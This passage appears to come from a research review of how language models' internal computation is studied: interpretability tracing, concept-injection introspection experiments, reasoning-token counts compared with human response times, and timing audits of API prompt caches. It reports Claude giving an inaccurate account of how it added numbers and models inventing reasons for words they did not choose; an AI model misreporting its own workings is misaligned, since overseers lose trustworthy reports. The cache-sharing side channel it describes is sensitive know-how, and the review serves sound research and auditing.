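A sum with two intermediate results shows the order in more detail. Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The lens's top word became 21 around 71% of the way through the network, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 in the final layers. Interventions confirmed that the model uses the three numbers at these depths. All three began rising in the lens's ranking well before the 71% point, so, as with the recordings of speech neurons, a content can arise before it is easiest to read.

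A model can form the content behind an answer at an earlier position in the text, and when the answer is several words away, this can happen long before the model writes it. The model may work out Texas while processing the word "Dallas", for example, but later positions can use that result only in higher layers. In Lindsey and colleagues' example, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a line ending in "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the preceding line break, before the model had written any of that line. Changing them there changed the last word, but changing them at other positions had no effect. In 25 other poems, injecting a chosen word at the line break made the line end with that word 70% of the time. However, the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

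### The sum 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The schoolbook method adds the 6 and the 9, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds the tens. The researchers instead found two paths running in parallel:

- One path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and gives a sum near 92.
- The other uses only the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5.

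The model needs both paths. The nearest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 95 and 85, and 95 is closer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the sum again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but adds using whatever method training happened to produce.

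The evidence for the two paths is stronger than the evidence against carrying, because the graph is incomplete and the replacement model could have missed a process that carries the 1. But the language model's explanation isn't evidence for such a process, because a model that had only read about carrying could write the same thing.

Mistakes might not distinguish the methods either. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. A model whose rough path gave a sum near 87 would also answer 85, because 85 is the nearest number ending in 5.

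Behaviour can also fail to show that a model is adding at all. Claude correctly predicted 1995 as the year of a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It could have added 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, or remembered the reference. Its features for adding a 6 and a 9 were active, and when the researchers replaced them with features for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the model was working out the last digit by addition.

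### Planting a concept and asking about it

In the Dallas and addition examples, researchers had to discover what was inside the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) put known content into the model and asked the model about it, so he could check its answer.

To obtain a pattern for "bread", he recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. During the test, he added a multiple of this pattern to the activations at one layer:

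*h*′ = *h* + *α* × (activations for "bread" − average for other words)

The number *α* is the strength of the injection. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the response. A trial succeeded only if the model claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly. A second model judged the responses.

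Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 randomly chosen words. That rate was for the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and the best injection strengths, 2 and 4. When Lindsey injected the concept later in the network, the model sometimes mentioned it without claiming to have detected anything, or claimed to have detected something only after mentioning it. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

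The public Claude models made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would have no false alarms in 100 trials about 5% of the time, so the rate is probably below 3%. Some versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests made many false claims.

A report with these rates leaves out most of what the activations contain. Suppose half the trials have an injection, and the model reports one on 20% of those trials and on none of the others. The mutual information between its "yes" or "no" and the presence of an injection is then about 0.11 bits. The activations carry the full 1 bit, because the researcher added the injection to them directly.

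Injecting "bread" also makes a model more likely to write "bread", and this would happen even if the model had no access to its own states. That effect is a weaker explanation for the model answering "yes" when asked whether it detects an injection. Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* reports that Lindsey considers this answer the most interesting part of the experiment.

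He tested two simpler explanations for the "yes". An injection might make the model agree with anything, so he injected the same concepts during unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say "yes" more often. The model might also claim a detection because that gave it a chance to talk about the injected concept, so he told it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections. However, the explanation in the prompt seems to help a great deal. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the injection.

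In another experiment, Lindsey replaced the model's reply to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. It usually called the word an accident. When he injected the concept "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have a similar effect. The model's answer about its intention therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, but its claim to have meant the word was false, because Lindsey had chosen it. The effect was strongest slightly over halfway through the network, so it probably involves a different mechanism from the detection of injected concepts.

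### Detecting a content or only a disturbance

A model could answer "yes" because it registered the concept *bread*, or because something had disturbed its activations. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They tested 821 concepts at many layers and strengths.

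| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a detection, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False claims without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The percentages in the first two rows cover only coherent responses. Both models most often detected injections made in roughly the first third of the network, much earlier than in Opus 4.1. The false-alarm rates are less certain than Lindsey's, because a model with a true rate of 10% would have about a 4% chance of making no false claims in 30 trials.

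The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, not things related to the content. If the models had partly registered the content, one would expect related guesses, such as "cake" for "bread". Qwen's most frequent wrong guess after "apple" was "dog", at 6%. The answer "dog" in this experiment is therefore very weak evidence that the model is in a state with the content dog.

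In a second experiment, Lederman and Mahowald made the model write the concept word before they asked the question. This raised Qwen's correct-naming rate by up to 17.7 percentage points but its detection rate by at most 11.4. Neither model ever claimed a detection when it had written the word without an injection. In a third experiment, they stopped the injection at the end of the question. Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but it mentioned the concept less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. Many of the correct answers apparently occur because the continuing injection makes the model more likely to write the word.

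The number of words Qwen wrote before naming a concept serves as a kind of response time. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while correct ones came after about 15 when the injection was at the earliest layer tested and 43 when it was at the latest. By then the injection might have affected the words Qwen had already written, so the model could have picked up the concept from its own text.

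Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They compare this with Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's influential account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation.

Some of the detections may not be of a disturbance. Lederman and Mahowald found that, with injections at many layers, the models said "yes" as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about themselves. At those layers, the injection may have made them more likely to agree with questions of this kind. Even at one of the better layers, an injected Qwen said on 29% of trials that it felt as if it had hands. It said "yes" less often to such questions than to the one about injected thoughts, so the researchers still think some of its detections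 are genuine.

Macar, Yang and others, whom Lindsey advised, also found modest rates of detection, with no false alarms, in models with publicly available weights. Models trained only to predict text did not show this ability. It appeared during later training that compares preferred and rejected responses.

Opus 4.1 may detect only that its processing has been disturbed, even though Lindsey found it less sensitive to random patterns than to concept patterns. The random patterns had to be larger before it detected any, and even then it detected only 9 of 100. But two patterns of equal size can disturb a network by different amounts. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle of the network, the next layer amplifies directions associated with words about ten times as much as random ones. Concept patterns contain some of these directions, so they may disturb the network more.

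The wrong guesses are also inconclusive. A model might register that a concept is out of place in the conversation, which requires some information about the concept, yet not pass on enough of that information to name it. Lederman and Mahowald's results show that a model can succeed at detection and fail at naming, but they do not show exactly what the detector responds to.

### Contents that can reach a report

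Gurnee and colleagues investigated which parts of a model's activations influence what it can report. J-space is their name for activations made up of a few of the word directions that the lens identifies. About 25 of these directions are noticeably active at any one position. The researchers split each concept's pattern into a J-space part and a remainder, and the J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the pattern's variance.

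Researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced part of its internal pattern for that item with the matching part of the pattern for another. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the pattern, which is much larger, did so on 5% of trials, and on none when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

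This is partly true by construction, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on the words a model writes. More surprisingly, the model also uses these directions for steps it never reports. In two-step questions, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate content changed the answer as predicted on 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it as predicted on 28% of trials, and on only 6% when the researchers kept the J-space fixed.

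If a state represents France, the model should also use it to answer different questions about France. Replacing it with the state for China did change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked on only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when their strength was doubled. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

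Other tasks don't depend on the J-space in this way. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space:

| Task | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Correct | Correct |

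The word "Spanish" was about equally easy to read with the lens in all four tasks, but the model used that representation only in the first two. To continue the passage, it must have used information about the language from elsewhere in its activations. An investigator who read the activations without intervening would have thought that all four tasks used the same representation.

The model can also use information about line length without putting a number into the J-space. When it continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length, it broke the new line in roughly the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked how long the lines were, and the model answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed that answer to 65 but did not move the line break.

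These results may explain how a model can name an injected concept even if its detector registers only a disturbance. Gurnee and colleagues wrote the beginning of the model's response, in which it claimed to have detected a thought. Without an injection, the model would most likely have named an elephant. When they injected the direction for "lightning" into the question only, the model wrote "lightning" only when it had to name the thought. The injection had ended by then, so the model must have retrieved the content from its earlier activations. Across many concepts, the model named the injected one on most trials. Disabling a small set of attention units cut the rate from 54% to 9%, which suggests that these units carry the information forward. The test doesn't show that the model would have noticed the injection, since the researchers had written that part of the answer.

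Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes selected contents available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the models have experiences. The J-space carries meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network, and the researchers do not know whether the earlier layers lack reportable contents or the lens fails to read them. The lens can also identify only single tokens, so it shows "prompt injection" (hidden instructions in a text that a model processes) as two separate words. It does not show how the words it finds relate to one another, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not establish that the model has attributed eight legs to the spider.

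## Reasoning models and the length of their working as a response time

The delay before a single token indicates little about how hard a question was, but a reasoning model can use more computation on some questions than on others by writing text, called reasoning tokens, before it answers. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. Several researchers now treat the number of reasoning tokens as a model's response time and compare it with the time people take.

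### Counting tokens instead of seconds

Someone who uses a reasoning model over the internet could simply time the answer. That delay has several parts:

delay ≈ wait for a free machine + time to process the question + tokens written ÷ tokens per second

Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens for a hard question at 50 tokens per second, which takes 20 seconds. If the machines are then busier and the rate drops to 20 tokens per second, an easier question that needs only 600 tokens takes 30 seconds. The company can also shorten some delays by reusing earlier computation.

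MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that MIT researchers counted tokens rather than measuring processing time, which depends more on the hardware than on the effort a problem requires. For any one model, the token count roughly measures how much computation came before the answer.

The token count is less useful for comparing different models, because a wordy model may write three times as much as a terse one for the same problem. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* uses the term token efficiency for the number of tokens a model generates for reasoning relative to the solution. Even within one model, similar counts can reflect different kinds of work, as *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) points out. One answer might take 500 tokens to work out, while another takes 100 to work out and 400 to check.

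### The same problems for people and DeepSeek-R1

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave the same problems to volunteers and to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with public weights. The published version covers seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning and the ARC challenge. In the ARC challenge, people and models see pairs of coloured grids, infer the rule that turns one grid into the other, and apply it to a new grid.

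De Varda's group asked whether the model used more tokens on problems that took people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports an average within-task correlation of 0.57, which corresponds to about a third of the variation in human response times. The correlation varied greatly between tasks. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) cites 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational reasoning, and *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) gives the highest as 0.89. De Varda's group found similar patterns in five other models with public weights.

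The correlation between average human response times and average token counts for whole tasks was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and the ARC challenge took the most of both. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because it rests on seven points. Any quantity that is small for sums and large for grid puzzles, including the number of symbols needed to write the problem down, would correlate well with the human averages. The within-task correlations are lower, but they are better evidence because they compare problems of the same kind.

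### Three objections and the replies

*PNAS*, which published the study, later printed three critical letters and a reply to each. The psychologist Marin Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that similar behaviour does not imply a similar mechanism. Both take longer to cover a longer distance, for example, but this shows nothing about how either one moves. De Varda and colleagues answered that the correlation is worth explaining even if people and models solve the problems differently. They claim only that both spend effort in a way that suits the problem. Psychologists had already found a similar limit in human data, since serial and parallel searches can produce identical response times.

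Ivan Vankov and his colleagues objected that nobody had shown that the extra tokens do anything. They varied the effort setting of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and found negligible effects on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote lengthy reasoning for "2 + 2 = ?". They suggested that it had learned how much text usually accompanies each kind of problem and was not adjusting its effort to the particular problem. De Varda's group replied that the length of the reasoning is linked to accuracy and varies with several sources of difficulty in arithmetic. Hu and Wang, citing this reply, treat the 2 + 2 example as a floor effect limited to trivial problems.

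Davidson adds that many reasoning models do not learn only by imitating worked examples. If reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, a model can learn to write more when more text makes a correct answer more likely. A study that Hu and Wang describe supports this. When researchers trained smaller models to imitate a larger model's reasoning text, the smaller models still wrote at length, but the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. Imitating long reasoning was evidently not enough to reproduce the stronger correlation.

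The third letter came from Yueqing Hu, who also co-wrote *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. He argued that the reasoning text may help the model produce its next words without faithfully describing the computation behind the answer. De Varda's group replied that the text's length can track difficulty even if the text is not faithful. For example, Claude said it carried the 1 when it had actually added in a different way, but a false account like this would still be longer for a sum with more digits.

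This reply is compatible with the correlation between length and difficulty, but it weakens what we can infer from it. If length can track difficulty even when the text misdescribes the work, we can't conclude from length alone that the model did the work by writing the text. Arthur notes that on some tasks, meaningless filler tokens can replace written reasoning, so the useful computation may happen in the activations without appearing in the text.

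### How item length can produce a correlation

People take longer to read a longer question, and a model may write more simply because there is more to repeat. In the following invented example, a person reads four words per second and then thinks for one or three seconds. The model restates the question, using five tokens per word, and then writes 20 or 60 more tokens.

| Words in question | Person: reading + thinking | Total | Model: restating + the rest | Total |
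|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 + 1 | 6 s | 100 + 20 | 120 tokens |
| 20 | 5 + 3 | 8 s | 100 + 60 | 160 tokens |
| 40 | 10 + 1 | 11 s | 200 + 60 | 260 tokens |
| 40 | 10 + 3 | 13 s | 200 + 20 | 220 tokens |

The two totals have a correlation of 0.86, but the person's thinking time does not correlate with the model's remaining tokens. For the short questions, thinking time and remaining tokens are both larger for the second question, while for the long questions they change in opposite directions.

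A partial correlation removes the part that length explains. If H is the human time, M the number of tokens and L the length of the question, then

r(H, M without L) = [r(H, M) − r(H, L) × r(M, L)] / √[(1 − r(H, L)²) × (1 − r(M, L)²)]

Both totals correlate at 0.93 with length. Since 0.93 × 0.93 is about 0.86, the numerator is zero, and so is the partial correlation.

Adjusting for length can also remove some of the difficulty that the researcher wants to measure. For example, a logic problem with six premises is longer than one with three, but it may also require more thought.

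### Explanations, effort settings and made-up words

Three studies from 2026 tested the correlation under different conditions. Arthur removed the effect of item length, and Hu and Wang varied the effort setting. *Pseudowords as probes*, by Chen, Loca and colleagues, used made-up Italian words.

| | Arthur | Hu and Wang | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the better explanation of a short story | Arithmetic, logic and everyday judgement | Choose the word closest in meaning |
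| Items | 160 | 448 across six tasks | 50 in each of two experiments |
| People | 120 | 24 to 310 per task | 60 per experiment |
| Reasoning models | 7 | 2, each at three settings | 2 |
| Correlation with human times | 0.23 to 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.91 | −0.10 to 0.28 |
| Item length removed | Yes | No | No, but each item had only three words |

Arthur's participants read the beginning and end of a story and chose which of two events better explained what happened in between. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone. Arthur chose this kind of reasoning, called abduction, because the form of the problem does not reveal its difficulty. A model might learn that certain forms of syllogism are hard and write more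 whenever one appears, but these stories have no comparable form to recognise.

Item length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with response time, so the adjustment was necessary. The table shows the correlations that remained after it. The strongest, 0.55, came from GPT-OSS-120B and explained 30% of the adjusted variation in human times. Some of that variation is noise that no model could explain, and Arthur estimated that GPT-OSS-120B explained 35% of the rest.

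The result is weaker evidence that training for reasoning is responsible. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model that Arthur told to think step by step, had a partial correlation of 0.20. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.33, but with 160 items the difference was not statistically significant.

Arthur also found that a single run of a model is a noisy measure, like a single person's response time. When he ran GPT-OSS-20B 25 times with some randomness in its choice of tokens and averaged the counts, the partial correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. People and models also tended to fail on the same items. People were right 82.5% of the time on items that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8% on those it got wrong.

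Hu and Wang expected the correlation to persist across effort settings if it reflected real differences in computation. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort. The correlation between task averages and human times was 0.89 at all three settings, and the average within-task correlation barely changed.

However, the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, they used almost the same number of tokens on average at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang say in their methods that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to change the length. They conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit on the text, while training determines how the model distributes tokens between problems. That is plausible, but the experiment then shows little about what would happen if something did make the model think more or less. Their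 statistical tests of the three settings were also inconclusive. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) likewise found that requesting a reasoning budget controls the length only indirectly, and so measured the tokens that models actually used.

Their comparison of easy and hard sums is more informative. It covered addition and subtraction, sums with and without carrying, three numbers and two, and two-digit and one-digit numbers. The models wrote more tokens for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, but these results are not independent, because each comparison appears at three settings that produced nearly the same text. Carrying is the best test because, unlike extra numbers or digits, it does not make a sum longer to read and copy. People took reliably longer when they had to carry in sums written in digits, but not in sums written in words. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote reliably more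 for carrying in digits, while the smaller model did not reproduce the human pattern as well. A fixed amount of text for each type of problem would not explain this difference.

Chen and colleagues used a task with no correct answers. In one experiment, people saw a real Italian word, such as *alcolismo*, and chose which of two made-up words, such as *enfi* and *mavinchi*, was closer to it in meaning. In the other, they matched a made-up word to one of two real words. The researchers ran o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 three times on each item, with and without an instruction to answer like a native Italian speaker.

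Only one of the eight correlations between token counts and human response times was statistically significant (0.28, for o4-mini). If there were no relation and the eight tests were independent, at least one would pass the usual threshold about a third of the time. In the second experiment, o4-mini wrote more for items on which people disagreed (correlations of 0.34 and 0.29), but DeepSeek-R1 did not. Chen and colleagues conclude that the results do not support a general correspondence between token counts and human difficulty.

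With 50 items, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be significant. If the true value were 0.33, as for DeepSeek-R1 in Arthur's study, a single test would fail to detect it roughly a third of the time. The experiment therefore does not rule out a modest relation, but it shows that one cannot assume the relation for a new task. In the first experiment, the models' choices agreed with individual people's choices at close to chance, so there is little reason to think that the same items were hard for both.

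### Difficulty chosen in advance

These studies mostly infer how hard an item is from how long people take over it, but Davidson set the difficulty beforehand. He showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which was more likely to break a policy on hate speech. If only one post contained a racist slur, people could decide from that alone, but if both contained the same slur, they had to weigh other things, such as the topic and the replies. The posts were all similar in length, and Davidson adjusted for slight differences in the number of input tokens.

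People took 31% longer when the language was equally offensive, and six reasoning models wrote between 51% and 306% more. Because Davidson changed the difficulty himself, this is better evidence than a correlation would be that both respond to difficulty. It does not show that people and models respond by the same process.

For individual decisions, the correlation between human response time and the number of tokens was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged the decisions for each combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging removes much of the noise from slow readers and distracted participants, but it also removes the differences between posts with the same slurs. A high correlation between group averages therefore doesn't mean that the number of tokens can predict how long someone will take over a particular pair of posts. The same caution applies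 to the correlation of 0.97 across whole tasks.

### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Averages for each question can also hide a difference between people and models. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question. People spent less time when they got it wrong, while reasoning models wrote more. Invented figures show how this can coexist with a strong correlation between questions:

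| | Person, right | Person, wrong | Model, right | Model, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 4 s | 3 s | 400 tokens | 600 tokens |
| Hard question | 8 s | 6 s | 800 tokens | 1,200 tokens |

Suppose a person takes twice as long on hard questions as on easy ones, and a reasoning model's working is also twice as long on the hard ones. A researcher who had only these averages would see close agreement. But the person's errors are quick, perhaps because people sometimes give up and guess, while the model's errors come after long working.

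This difference in how they use their effort is a reason not to treat a long reasoning text as equivalent to a long human response time. Length also does not always rise with difficulty. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* cites Shojaee and others, who found that models' reasoning effort collapsed on the hardest problems. A short text may therefore mean that the problem was easy or that it was beyond the model.

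Some of the extra length in wrong answers may be a side effect of how models write. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,023 responses from a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Wrong answers contained twice as many hesitation words, such as "wait" and "hmm", as correct ones. Harder problems could explain part of this difference, but when the researchers inserted a single "wait" into responses that had none, the model became about 100 times as likely to write the word again over the next 20 positions. A chance "wait" can therefore lengthen a response even if the problem stays the same, and a model that keeps rechecking may reach its token limit before it answers.

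### When the answer is fixed

The token count gives only the latest time at which the information behind an answer became available. If a model writes 1,000 reasoning tokens and then answers "B", the information behind "B" was available by the end of those tokens, but it may have been there after 50. As with picture naming, a more precise estimate requires other evidence.

Researchers can look for the answer in the activations before the model states it, or stop the reasoning early and make the model answer. According to marekkowal's blog post *80% of Your AI's Thinking May Be Theatre*, a team from Harvard and Goodfire AI, an interpretability company, used both methods. On straightforward questions, the model's internal confidence settled on the correct answer almost immediately, but the model kept writing. Stopping it at that point cut token use by up to 80% with comparable accuracy.

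Reading the answer from a model's activations is not enough to show that the model has settled on it. Suppose a program uses the activations after the first ten tokens to predict the final answer, and is right 70% of the time. The program may be relying only on the fact that the correct option in such questions is often the longest, and the model might still change its answer later. Stopping the reasoning early is a stronger test, because it shows whether the model can reach the same answer without the rest.

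That test can also miss changes in individual answers. A model could get 90 out of 100 questions right with and without the later text, yet lose ten correct answers and gain ten others. To test commitment on one question, an experimenter could let the model continue many times from the same point, with some randomness, and count how often it ended with the same answer. An answer reached 98 times out of 100 was almost fixed at that point, while one reached 60 times was only the most likely, even if a program could read it from the activations.

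After its reasoning is cut, the model also has to write a new answer, which can change the result by itself. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* describes how to allow for this in coding tasks. The researcher has the model write a new answer from its full stored reasoning and compares it with the answer from a shortened version. Suppose accuracy was 90% originally, 86% when the model rewrote its answer from the full text, and 84% when it had only half the text. Removing half the reasoning lowered accuracy by two percentage points, and rewriting the answer accounted for the other four. The study found that models often write more reasoning than the final solution needs.

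Removing particular words tests whether they matter. Ding and colleagues made their model much less likely to write "wait", "hmm" and six similar words while it solved mathematics problems from the MATH500 set. Accuracy stayed about the same at all five levels of difficulty, and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. They also cite Qian and others, who found that the mutual information between a model's response tokens and its final answer peaked at words such as "hmm", "wait" and "therefore".

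The two results together suggest that the answer may be easiest to read at places the model doesn't need. But the experiments used different methods, and the model in Ding's study may have used other words for the same purpose. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) raises a related problem with prompts that ask for longer or shorter reasoning. These prompts also change the content of the reasoning, so a change in accuracy may have nothing to do with length.

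Settling on an answer early also affects the comparison with people. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens for an easy question and settles its answer after 200, but writes 2,000 for a hard one and settles its answer after 1,800. The hard question took twice as many tokens in total, but nine times as many before the answer was settled. Human response times also include some time after the decision, but pressing a key takes only a fraction of a second, and that time varies little between questions. A reasoning model can write most of its response after the decision.

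## Commercial models known only by their outputs and delays

Customers of a commercial language model see its text, how long the text took to arrive and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens. The company withholds the activations and often the size of the network. Outsiders have still worked out some exact facts about these systems because they know roughly what kind of system each one is. For example, the delay before a reply can reveal how the company runs the model.

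### Faster replies to repeated beginnings

Many companies that run language models use prompt caching, which means storing some of the activations from a processed prompt for a while. If another prompt begins with the same tokens, the system can load the stored activations and process only the rest, so the reply starts sooner.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else was likely to have sent. In one condition, they sent a prompt up to 25 times and then measured the delay for a second prompt with the same first 95%. In the other, they measured the delay for a completely new prompt. They collected 250 delays in each condition, in random order so that busy periods would affect both alike.

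If earlier prompts have no effect, both sets of delays come from the same distribution. The researchers checked this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, the same measure that van Valkenhoef and colleagues applied to visual search:

*D* = largest value of [share of repeated prompts answered by time *t* − share of new prompts answered by time *t*]

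Suppose that after 400 ms, 60% of replies to repeated prompts have started but only 20% of replies to new prompts have. If that is the largest gap at any time, *D* is 0.4. With 250 delays in each condition and no caching, the probability of a gap of at least *D* is about e^(−250*D*²), or about 4 in 10¹⁸ when *D* is 0.4. Gu and colleagues required a probability below 1 in 100 million, which requires a gap of about 0.27. They used a stricter threshold when they ran several versions of a test.

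The researchers then sent the first prompt from one account and measured the delay from another, to test whether customers shared stored work. They detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), unrelated customers shared a cache. Sharing a cache is a privacy risk because one customer's delays then depend on what other customers have sent.

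For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Gu and colleagues found cache sharing within an organisation but not between organisations, as the companies' documentation described. DeepSeek's responses included counts of the tokens taken from the cache, which confirmed that the researchers' prompts had used it, but the delays showed no detectable difference. The test can therefore show that a provider uses caching, but it cannot rule it out.

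### An embedding model that reads in one direction

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small was one of the systems that shared stored work. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which programs use to compare texts by meaning. OpenAI had not published this model's design. In some embedding models, each token can use information only from earlier tokens, as in a chat model, while in others each token can use information from the whole text.

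The difference determines whether a system can reuse stored work. The sentences "The bank was steep" and "The bank was closed" begin with the same three words. If information flows only forwards, the activations for those words are the same in both sentences, so the system can reuse them. If later words can affect earlier ones, the activations for "bank" depend on whether the sentence ends in "steep" or "closed", so the system has to compute them again.

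Gu and colleagues got faster replies from the embedding model even when two prompts had different endings. The embedding changed when the ending changed, so OpenAI was not simply returning a stored embedding for any similar text. Assuming that the model is a transformer, the standard design for language models, they concluded that it reads in one direction only.

The embeddings themselves also showed signs of caching. In one series of 25 identical requests, six replies took 32 to 39 ms and the rest took 76 to 280 ms. The six fast replies all contained the same embedding, which differed very slightly from the usual one. Gu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI stored the activations at lower precision than it used to compute them.

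A lack of fast replies would not show that a model reads in both directions. *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes* (July 2026), a developer's forum post, reported that GPT-5.6 reused stored work only when the entire prompt was identical. GPT-5.6 is a chat model, and nearly all chat models read in one direction. OpenAI's prompt caching guide suggests a simpler reason. From GPT-5.6 onwards, the system saves the beginning of a prompt only up to certain boundaries, by default the end of the latest message, so a change within that message prevents a match. Anthropic describes a similar rule for Claude, that changing anything before a boundary makes the entry stored there unusable.

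### Cache sharing since the 2024 audit

Gu and colleagues told the providers what they had found, and at least five made changes. OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache between organisations before the study came out. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) ran similar tests on one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. He also tested them through OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many providers.

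| Provider | Called directly | Through OpenRouter | Through OpenRouter, with the customer's own provider account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Sharing, shown by delays | No sharing found |
| Groq | No sharing found | Sharing, shown by reported token counts | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Sharing on 4.8% of requests, shown by reported token counts | No sharing found |

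The providers kept their own customers apart, but OpenRouter normally sent all requests from its own account, so the providers treated its customers as one organisation. Customers who supplied their own provider accounts avoided the problem.

Some of these results would have been misleading if Fahey had relied on delays alone. OpenAI's token counts showed caching within one account but its delays did not, so the evidence that OpenAI keeps accounts' caches separate comes from the counts. At Groq, replies that used the cache within one account took 766 ms on average, compared with 460 ms for those that did not.

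Company documents mostly agree with Fahey's results for direct use. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101* says only members of the same organisation can share a cache, and Microsoft says Azure does not share caches between subscriptions. Anthropic also promised isolation between organisations in an older document, *Prompt Caching (beta)*. OpenAI's guide now recommends separate cache keys for developers who want to keep their own customers apart. Neither Fahey's tests nor these documents cover Deep Infra, Lepton, Perplexity or Replicate.

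OpenAI's responses also state how many tokens came from the cache, so customers no longer have to infer this from the delay.

### Scores that reveal the width of a network

The probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens can reveal something more exact. The model's final activations form a hidden vector, **h**, of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width. Each token in the vocabulary has its own *d* weights, and its score is the sum of the hidden numbers multiplied by those weights. If the matrix *W* contains the weights of every token, then

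scores = *W***h**

*W* stays the same for every prompt, and only **h** changes. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 2,048 therefore produces 100,000 scores that can vary in at most 2,048 independent ways.

A toy model with five words and a width of two shows how an outsider could discover this:

| Word | Weights | Prompt 1, **h** = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, **h** = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, **h** = (5, 5) |
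|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| cat | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
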